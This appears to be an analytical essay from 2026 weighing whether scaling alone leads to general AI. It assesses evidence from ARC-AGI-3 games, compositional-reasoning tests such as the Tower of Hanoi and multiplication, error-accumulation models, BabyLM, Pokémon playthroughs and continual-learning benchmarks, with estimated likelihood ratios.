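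Even an unproven suspicion weakens the evidence a good deal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on games similar to those in the test. With such training, the chance of success is 0.7 if scaling suffices and 0.6 if models lack efficient skill acquisition. Without it, the chances are 0.4 and 0.1. Averaging gives 0.55 and 0.35, so a success favours the view that scaling suffices by about 1.6 to 1. If an auditor could rule out the special training, the same success would favour that view by 4 to 1. These numbers are invented too, but they show that an audit of the training data might be more informative than another high score.

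Another objection is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same move in the same position always has the same result, a correct solution exists, and the game makes clear when the player has completed a level. Marcus expects Astra, like other recent models, to do best where answers are easy to verify, as they are in these games. The free thinking time also helps more here than it would elsewhere, because a player who has worked out the rules of a predictable game can test a plan mentally before carrying it out. Dealing with a customer or machine whose behavior changes from day to day requires more learning through repeated trials. Astra's low move count may therefore not carry over to less predictable settings.

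Many models still do badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar score on the puzzles, 83.9%, but scored 72.44% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark Open all scored under 6% on the games. Poor results from smaller models are consistent with the scaling-suffices view, according to which abilities depend on size and training. Some of these models may also have run without memory features.

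But success on one unfamiliar format does not guarantee success on the next, since a model can solve four-fifths of the puzzles and almost none of the games. Practice with the format probably explains some of the puzzle scores, and could turn out to explain the game scores too. Launch results on another new format would help settle this, provided its designers had not chosen it because current models failed at it.

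### Familiar problems with changed details

Researchers have also tested how models handle unfamiliar tasks by slightly changing tasks that the models do well. This avoids much of the selection problem, because researchers can compare each model's score on the altered task with its score on the original.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar and altered versions of 11 kinds of task. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but did much worse in base 9, where the only difference in procedure is carrying at nine instead of ten. It was also worse at judging whether chess openings were legal when knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. The study included separate questions to check whether the model understood the changed rules. GPT-4's scores usually stayed above chance, so it had learned something about the general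 procedures, but it relied heavily on the familiar versions.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, though the strongest models lost little. Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered scores more, by as much as 65%, and by about 17% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. For example, when a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted those five from the total.

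At the time, these results supported Marcus's claim that networks follow a rule near their training examples but not elsewhere. They were weaker evidence that the problem would last. The better models' performance already dropped less, and many adults would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10.

A model that has learned the right rule can still answer variants of a question inconsistently. If it makes random slips on 3% of its answers, it will get all of five variants right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). A missing ability should instead produce errors that cluster on particular kinds of question. The mistakes on questions with irrelevant remarks did cluster in this way, so they are stronger evidence for Marcus's view than inconsistency alone.

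### Ratios for each missing ingredient

The ranges below are judgements. Each compares the view that scaling is enough with the hypothesis that the named ingredient is missing, after allowing for the evidence already counted, including o3's puzzle scores and Astra's symbolic notes. The last row assumes that each of the five ingredients is equally likely to be the missing one.

| Missing ingredient | Ratio | Main reasons |
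|---|---|---|
| Efficient acquisition of skills (Chollet) | 1.5 to 4 | Astra learned private games in fewer moves than people, but the developers may have practised on similar ones |
| Symbols and explicit world models (Marcus) | 1.1 to 1.6 | The best models complete levels that combine familiar mechanics in new ways, but the games have simple, fixed rules |
| World models learned from perception (LeCun) | 0.9 to 1.1 | The games have simple grids and predictable rules, so they hardly test an understanding of the physical world |
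| Goals and learning from experience (Sutton) | 1.1 to 1.7 | Astra found out the goals of games by acting, but people had designed every game to be learnable |
| Continual learning (Patel, Byrnes) | 0.9 to 1.3 | Keeping a record was enough for a short game, which says little about months in a job |
| The missing-ingredient view as a whole | 1.1 to 1.5 | The strong result against Chollet's version hardly affects the others |

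## Combining known steps in new ways

Someone who knows how to multiply single digits and how to carry can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. This is an example of compositional reasoning, which means solving a new problem by combining known parts or steps in a new way. Gary Marcus expects neural networks to keep having trouble with it. A model can get such a problem wrong because it cannot combine the steps, or because it combines them correctly but makes a mistake in executing one. Much of the disagreement over the evidence is about which of these happened.

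### Systematic thought

The argument goes back to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn contrasted memorising a phrase book with knowing a language in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. A traveller can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But a native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They thought that animals have it too, since it would be strange to find one that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

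Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that the thoughts "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same parts in different arrangements, and that the mind operates on this structure. A network of simple connected units need not contain such parts, so it could represent the first thought without being able to represent the second. They accepted that someone could build a systematic network, but objected that nothing in the design guaranteed it would be systematic.

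*Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who models the mind as a network. Either the network cannot explain systematicity, and the theory is inadequate, or it explains systematicity by implementing a symbolic "language of thought", and is no longer an alternative to symbols. The second half matters to psychologists but is not a problem for AI, because a network that learned to implement a symbol system would still have the ability. The 1988 argument leaves open whether training produces systematic behaviour, which is what matters for AI.

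In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can combine known steps in new ways. They used SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands, such as "walk left and run", that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. When they split the commands at random between training and testing, their networks got over 99% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on many combinations of the other verbs but showed them "jump" only by itself. A child who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can understand "jump twice" without being taught it. The best network got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

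In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on thousands of small language-learning exercises in which the meanings of words kept changing, so it could do well only by working out how words combine. It then learned a made-up language from a few examples about as well as people, who got roughly 80% right. It also made almost no mistakes on SCAN's "jump" commands, but it failed completely on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in its training.

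Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a neural network's design does not guarantee systematic behaviour, but training can produce it. This counts against the claim that systematic behaviour needs built-in symbols. It is weaker support for scaling, because Lake and Baroni had to design the training exercises for this purpose. Their training also did not solve the problem of length, which later critics focused on.

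### Long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers. It got 59% of problems right when both numbers had three digits, 4% when they had four and none when they had five. Training GPT-3 on a very large number of these problems made it nearly perfect on the sizes it was trained on, but it failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of a calculation to pieces seen in training, without learning the general procedure, and that early mistakes then carry through to later steps.

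Newer models can multiply larger numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% on multiplication with up to eight digits, though every model failed at fifteen. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit products, so the manageable size grew from about 9 products to about 64. If each product fails independently and one failure ruins the answer, GPT-4's 59% at three digits implies an error rate of nearly 6% per product, and a score of 50% at eight digits implies about 1%. At that lower rate, a model would get a fifteen-digit problem, which takes 225 products, right only about 9% of the time. This comparison is rough because it ignores carrying and the two studies used different prompts. Still, the failure at fifteen digits is about what we would expect from a model that can carry out the procedure but makes occasional errors.

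Apple researchers reported the best-known failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used puzzles that can be lengthened without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 and ten need 1,023. Each model answered 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 began to fail at seven or eight disks and, with a few more disks, failed every time.

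Other details looked worse for the models. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it wrote less reasoning, even though it had plenty of tokens left. Giving it the algorithm made no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. In that puzzle, three actors and their agents must cross in a two-seat boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

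Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. Listing every move takes about ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit is reached at 12 or 13 disks, and one model had written that it was stopping to keep its answer short. The test also marked models down for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran few trials.

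Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They were right that output limits do not explain the main result. The eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and stopping early would not explain why the first illegal move typically came around the 40th of 255 moves.

The programs are harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues objected that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise, so a correct program may show only recall. But if the models know the procedure that well, their failure to write out 255 moves is not evidence that they lack it. Neither result is much evidence about whether models can combine known steps in *new* ways.

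The river crossing is better evidence for Apple's view because its solution is so short. If a model can make 31 correct moves in one puzzle, small errors adding up should not make it fail within 11 moves in another. The model may instead have failed to find a safe sequence or, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest, seen too few similar examples in training.

Newer models do better on this puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. Most models often broke down on river crossings from the second level onwards, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable throughout. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not break down at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro was the strongest on logical formulas, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's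 Cube. If one general skill were growing with scale, we would expect the same models to lead on every puzzle. Differences in what each company trained its models on would explain the pattern more easily. The study counts an incomplete answer as a "collapse", so Lawsen's complaint about unfinished lists may apply to some of the failures.

### How small errors add up

The 100-step job in the earlier discussion of coding agents is one case of a general formula. If errors are independent and any error ruins the result, a model with reliability p per step completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 1,000 steps, the less reliable model almost never finishes:

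| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to 50%. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting each step right. This gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. The more reliable model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it could do tasks ten times as long.

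The same arithmetic can produce what looks like a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern-matching, because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually, but a constant error rate would also produce an abrupt drop.

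Sinha and colleagues also tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first total right almost every time, but even the best model answering without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Within the same family, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step reliably. This is unusually clean evidence that size helps with long sequences, since the task and the training method stayed much the same.

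However, the errors were not independent. Models made more mistakes when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100 steps in a single turn, while the related model without it failed at four. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

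Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different formula. At each step, a transformer has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, using a mechanism called attention. They suggest that attention is always slightly off, that the errors build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions, q, in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, their formula reduces to

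accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

Here is how this compares with pⁿ when both give 50% at 100 steps:

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy is almost perfect on short tasks and then falls quickly as tasks get longer, which resembles Apple's curves. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, and it fitted most of them well, whereas pⁿ did not. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and told the model which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell with length. Supplying the algorithm would not be expected to help a model that has trouble carrying it out, though Apple's researchers were surprised that it did not help.

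Noise does not explain all the errors. With twelve disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before the 50th move, but with ten it got past the 100th without one, although the early moves should be equally easy. Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in ordinary addition did not fit their curve, perhaps because it used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it use one method, its errors fitted the curve. A symbolic program would apply the same rule at every length, so this inconsistency gives Marcus some support.

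### Repairing errors

The formula pⁿ assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Suppose a model is 99% reliable at each step, and a checker catches 99% of its wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and sends the model back to try again. About one accepted step in 10,000 is then wrong. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of success rises from 0.004% to about 90%. If the checker catches only 90% of wrong steps, the chance of success is 36%.

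*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a practical demonstration. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It gave every move to a separate call to a language model, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and took repeated votes until one answer was ahead by a fixed number, k. If each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

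1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99% reliability, a lead of three votes would give only a 34% chance of completing all the moves, while a lead of four would give a 99% chance. A decision takes only about four votes on average. Without voting, the chance of success would be effectively zero.

This refutes the argument that small errors must eventually defeat any language model on a long task. But voting works only when the model is right more often than wrong at every step and its errors are reasonably independent. If the same misconception affects every vote, a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) notes that models' messages to each other can be persuasive and confidently wrong, which makes open-ended discussion between them even less dependable than voting. MAKER's designers also decided how to divide the work into single moves.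 That division is much of what compositional reasoning requires, so the million moves are strong evidence of reliability but weak evidence of the ability to combine steps.

### How much fits in one pass

A more theoretical argument concerns steps that must happen in order. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. This limits how many serial steps it can take before writing a token, however long the question is. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps cups thousands of times. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the ball for every length of sequence if it must answer without writing intermediate steps.

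Chain of thought removes this bound because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. The model can write down where the ball is after each swap. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that transformers gain little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number can grow as any polynomial in the length, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include multiplication and much practical computing. Raju and Netrapalli cite such results against the idea that language models cannot express compositional procedures.

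These theorems prove that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them or that a real model will follow its own notes correctly for a thousand steps. The negative result is just as easy to overuse, because it concerns what happens as problems grow without limit. A network with a hundred layers may have more than enough layers for a ten-step problem. Researchers have to measure how much a trained model can do without writing anything down.

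A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes successfully 50% of the time. METR's better-known time horizons allow models to reason in full, while the paper *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, measured models that had to answer immediately. It estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon at three minutes. Its median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

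In September 2026 the same researchers tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought (CoT) at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics. If either figure is roughly right, Astra passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early and may have reached the level expected for 2030.

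The estimate depends heavily on an assumption, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where it fails. Without any adjustment, the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter asked what evidence supported the assumption, and the researchers agreed that the lack of long tasks was a serious limitation. Removing the tasks that Astra had nearly mastered, instead of adding imaginary ones, gave an estimate of nine minutes, which is probably too low but would still exceed the forecast.

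The raw scores don't depend on this assumption. In one test, a model follows a chain of lookups, where each answer determines the next lookup. Each lookup is trivial, so the only difficulty is combining them. GPT-5.5 got 63% right without written reasoning, and Astra got 100%, including on chains of ten. On ARC-AGI-2, the score rose from 1% to 55%. Astra still did poorly on puzzles with many interlocking steps, scoring 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a similar puzzle that involves arithmetic.

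Larger or better-trained networks can evidently perform more steps in a single pass. Scale alone may not explain this, since OpenAI could also have changed Astra's design or trained it specifically on such problems.

### A fixed wall or a moving limit?

Transformers may collapse at much the same complexity at any scale, or they may always have a limit, but one that rises as developers enlarge and train them. Since 2023 the limit has risen in multiplication, river-crossing puzzles, running totals and chains of lookups. Some of this could come from practice on similar problems or from differences between studies, so the probability of such a record might be 0.05 to 0.15 even if the limit is fixed. If the limit rises with scale and training, the probability might be 0.8 or 0.9. These estimates are judgements, and they favour a rising limit by a factor of 5 to 15.

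That is much stronger than the evidence for the view that scaling suffices as a whole, because few people who think an ingredient is missing are committed to a fixed limit. Marcus can accept that models handle longer problems each year and still expect them to fail when familiar parts appear in new arrangements. The inconsistent methods and the uneven results across puzzles give him some support. Much of the improvement came with reasoning training, which someone who defines the paradigm by the methods of 2020 would count as an added ingredient. Using the January 2026 list, and allowing for the ARC results already counted, a reasonable range is 1.2 to 2 in favour of scaling over Marcus's version. The range against the missing-ingredient view as a whole is only 1.05 to 1.15, since LeCun, Sutton and those who emphasise continual learning never predicted that models would be unable to multiply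 long numbers or move disks between pegs.

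## Learning from little data and learning during use

People who say that AI learns inefficiently may mean that developers use enormous amounts of data in pretraining, that a trained model can need a lot of experience to pick up a new task, or that it may keep nothing from that experience once the task is over. A model can be inefficient in one of these ways and efficient in another. GPT-6 Astra trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Its weights were the same after the games as before. People who argue against scaling often switch from one of these meanings to another.

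### Words heard and words read

A child hears about 50 million words by the age of five, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. They cite several studies which find that children at that age process syntax much as adults do. LeCun puts the training data for a large language model at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, though developers seldom publish totals for their newest models. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 300,000 to 450,000 times as many words as the child hears.

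That ratio compares very different achievements, since no five-year-old can write accounting software or summarise a court judgment in Korean. It would be fairer to train a model on about as many words as a child encounters and test it on something children learn. Researchers have run a contest of this kind, the BabyLM Challenge, since 2023. Its main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of training text. The usual test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The score is how often the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

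The best model in the review by Bazin and colleagues scored 81% on a grammar test after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score about 90%. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some of the small models did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trains its Llama models on trillions of tokens, so most of that text evidently adds little to their knowledge of ordinary grammar.

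Models do worse on rarer constructions. On a test of the constructions that linguists discuss when they ask how children learn syntax, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. The training was also less like a child's learning than the word limits suggest. Most models went through their text between three and ten times, and only about a tenth of the training text for the model that scored 86% was speech directed at children.

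Progress has been uneven. The organisers of the 2025 contest reused the previous year's winning design as a baseline. In the 100-million-word track, it scored 63.0 on language tasks, while the best new entry scored 58.4. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for 2026. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe their entry, which ranked first in that track when they submitted it and scored 11 points above their baseline. Part of the gain came from having a large language model summarise and translate the training text, which passes on some of what the large model learned from far more data.

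Charpentier and colleagues also looked into testing the small models using prompts without worked examples, instead of training them further on each task. They concluded that models with so little pretraining data do not reliably learn from a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So part of the huge amount of pretraining data may be needed to give models the ability to learn quickly afterwards.

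### How much could evolution have supplied?

Defenders of scaling often reply that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so we should compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together. Noam Chomsky made a version of this argument about language. He reasoned that what children hear fits infinitely many grammars, so they must be born with constraints on which ones they consider. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results neither refute nor establish this.

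The size of the genome limits what evolution could have passed on. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 775 megabytes. The text in LeCun's calculation comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, roughly 100,000 times as much. A network with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the brain has around 100 trillion connections, the genome has one bit for every 16,000 of them.

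A short program can generate a long pattern, so these figures don't limit how much brain wiring evolution influenced. Genes could specify a rule for connecting neurons and apply it billions of times. They could also specify a method of learning and drives such as an interest in faces and voices. But they could not store anything like the miscellaneous facts in a pretrained model, because facts about particular words and places do not compress into a rule. The part of the genome that separates people from chimpanzees is smaller still. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. Even at ten bits per change, the human half comes to only about 20 megabytes, though other kinds of genetic change add to it.

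The reply is therefore a little awkward for its proponents. Evolution's contribution to the child looks much more like an efficient way of learning than a large store of data, and Chollet and Sutton say current models lack such a way of learning. Proponents can answer that pretraining may find one by itself, since models do begin to learn from their prompts once they have trained on enough text. We have to watch trained models learn to find out how good that method is.

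### From StarCraft to Pokémon

The best-known case of slow learning is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. According to Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then practised against versions of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compares this with a deliberately exaggerated human who plays 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That adds up to about 23 years of playing time, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much.

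DeepMind trained a league of agents, so the total amount of play may exceed what any one of them played. More importantly, AlphaStar knew nothing except StarCraft, while a person who opens the game for the first time already knows what a map, an army and a shortage are. AlphaStar's training is therefore closer to pretraining than to a trained model learning something new, and Bouchard's essay is wrong to apply the factor of 2,500 to every skill a language model might need.

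In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. The month before, Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over months. The step count is a poor measure of improvement over earlier models because Opus 4.7 could press more buttons in each step, as a commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* pointed out.

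Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, reports in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) that Fable took about 50 hours on the game, not far from what she would expect of a ten-year-old. She estimates that the child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. She concludes from this that Claude seems significantly more efficient at learning the game.

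Over 50 hours, the child's brain would perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. To match that total, the model would have to process 450 million tokens, or 2,500 a second throughout the game. Cotra gives no token count, but qingze's blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* gives enough detail for an estimate. Fable took 2,000 turns in six and three-quarter hours there, or about 15,000 in 50 hours at that pace. A typical turn added about 1,100 tokens to a stored history of nearly 19,000. Counting only the new tokens, the model would perform about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 28 times fewer than the child's brain. If the computer had to reprocess the whole history every turn, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁰, still a third less than the child's.

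So the arithmetic supports Cotra, given her inputs. Her weakest input is the brain's computing speed, which estimates put anywhere from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the lowest estimate is right, the model would have used three or four times as much computation as the child. The child might also finish sooner, since qingze puts a human playthrough at about 25 hours.

Her comparison leaves out the model's prior knowledge. A ten-year-old may have played other Pokémon games, but has probably not read twenty years of walkthroughs. In qingze's replication, which used a Chinese translation of the game, Fable won the first badge after 1,785 turns. Early on, its notes included a plan to fetch "Oak's Parcel", an item that the game did not mention for another 141 turns. It also correctly predicted which Pokémon its rival would choose, although the prompt had told it not to rely on its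 memory of Pokémon games. qingze also tried the same model on Pokémon Crystal, which it seemed to remember only in outline. There, the model spent 763 turns, including restarts, without getting past one early route. These were single runs, but they suggest that much of what looked like learning in FireRed was recall.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to become able to play. Ten years of waking life, at Cotra's rate, come to about 2 × 10²³ operations. If Fable's training took 10²⁶, the ceiling that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models, that is nearly 500 times as much. This difference matters less than it seems to, because one training run serves millions of users. Another problem is that computation doesn't measure experience. Cotra prefers to compare computation because she wants to know how well a model improves over hours of play without special software. Computation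 is a good guide to what learning costs, but the amount of experience needed also matters. A new employee who has to make 50 mistakes with real customers to learn the job is worse than one who has to make five, however little each of them has to think.

### Learning within a single job

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) offers cleaner evidence of learning during use. It gives agents 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, with feedback on their submissions over at least 12 hours. An agent's best score could rise just because it makes more attempts, so *EdgeBench* also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each with 12 hours in total. In one, the model worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, and only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh starts 36.1,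 so the model did gain from its own experience.

On 18 tasks where models' first attempts scored about the same, newer models improved more over two hours. The improvement grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a trend *EdgeBench* summarises as a doubling about every three months. Equal first scores do not guarantee equal knowledge, since a newer model may know more techniques that only become useful later. Still, the result matches the scaling-suffices view's prediction that better models would learn more from the same experience.

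The learning also levels off. Averaged over all the tasks, the score after t hours closely follows

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after 12, so it had three-quarters of its final score in the first sixth of the time. People's learning curves flatten too, but in a skilled job they usually flatten over months.

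### What remains afterwards

When one of these runs ends, the network is unchanged. A new copy starts from the beginning unless somebody gives it the old copy's history, as a long context or as notes. Patel and Byrnes doubt that this can replace lasting change in the model. Several groups tested such substitutes in 2026.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives models sequences of related tasks in six fields and compares each system with a version without memory. The best system achieved only 25.4% of the normalised gain. Keeping earlier work in the context beat purpose-built memory systems on most tasks, and stored material often hurt performance because the systems drew false generalisations or kept outdated beliefs. Similarly, a small model in one of qingze's early Pokémon runs wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and then relied on that note instead of the screen for more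 than 1,800 turns.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent whose weights stayed fixed kept an external memory of which attempts had succeeded and how people had corrected it. With Mistral Large as the model, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as the same model with a fixed reference library, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Anthropic reports that saved notes improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. Models are evidently getting better at using notes as they improve overall. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which argues for building on memory without changing the model, acknowledges that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

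Notes and long contexts have some advantages over changes to the network. People can read a note, correct it and copy it to a thousand other agents, and adding one does not cause catastrophic forgetting. But they have limited room. Someone who reads and hears 25,000 words a day at work takes in about three million words in six months, which is too much for a context of a million tokens. The model must therefore summarise, and summaries lose information. *EdgeBench* gives some idea of how much. In one experiment, Opus 4.8 finished 4.4 points higher with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000, although it had the same files in both versions. Some skills may also be impossible to put into words, since reading a radiologist's notes on ten thousand scans would not make someone a radiologist.

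### A test of the substitutes

The tests so far are short. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares agents that have no experience, full records of earlier attempts, or a written summary of those attempts, but the agents practise on just two tasks before each test. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges professional assignments in sequences of five levels. Both give an agent far less experience than a person gets from six months in a job.

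A better experiment would use an ordinary job with many unwritten rules, such as handling claims at an insurance company, and run for six months. It would compare new human employees with four versions of one model. The first would start each day with no memory of earlier days, the second would keep as much history as its context could hold, the third would write its own notes, and the fourth would update its weights as it worked. All of them would see the same cases and get the same feedback. Each month the experimenters would test them on new cases, including some that needed old skills and some of an unfamiliar kind. Halfway through, the company would change several rules. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which studies agents doing a series of machine-learning projects, suggests separately measuring how experience changes an agent's starting point, what it tries and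 its final result.

If notes are enough, the note-taking model should still be improving in the sixth month at about the rate of the new employees, and it should stop applying the old rules soon after they change. If lasting change in the network is necessary, the versions with notes and long contexts should level off early while the people continue to improve. If the version with changing weights also kept improving, we would know that the other versions lacked those lasting changes. If it levelled off too, the cause might be a poor method of updating the weights or something else entirely.

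In a cheaper version of this test, an experienced employee writes down everything a successor should know, and a model does the job using that document. If the model works as well as the employee, the document contains most of what the job teaches. If it does much worse, the test should be repeated with a new hire to see whether the fault lies in the document or the model.

### When is data hunger a problem?

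If models always needed a thousand times as much experience as people, they would never meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires human efficiency. Under the definition used here, this would count against scaling only if developers could not get that much data for important tasks.

Many tasks can supply large amounts of practice. StarCraft produced 60,000 years of it because a computer can run many copies of the game at once, faster than real time. Programming and formal mathematics can also be practiced this way, since software can check the results. Deployed models can also pool their experience. If a person needs 100 working days to learn a job, a model that needed a thousand times as much experience would require 100,000 days. Ten thousand copies would collect that in ten days, if their owners allowed the developer to train on it.

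Bouchard lists cases where this would not work. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist, for privacy reasons. Important negotiations happen in private, and some factory equipment appears in few videos or none. In other cases the data do not exist yet, because an opponent has just changed tactics or a company has just reorganised. Pooling helps little here, since copies at ten thousand companies are each learning a different set of customs.

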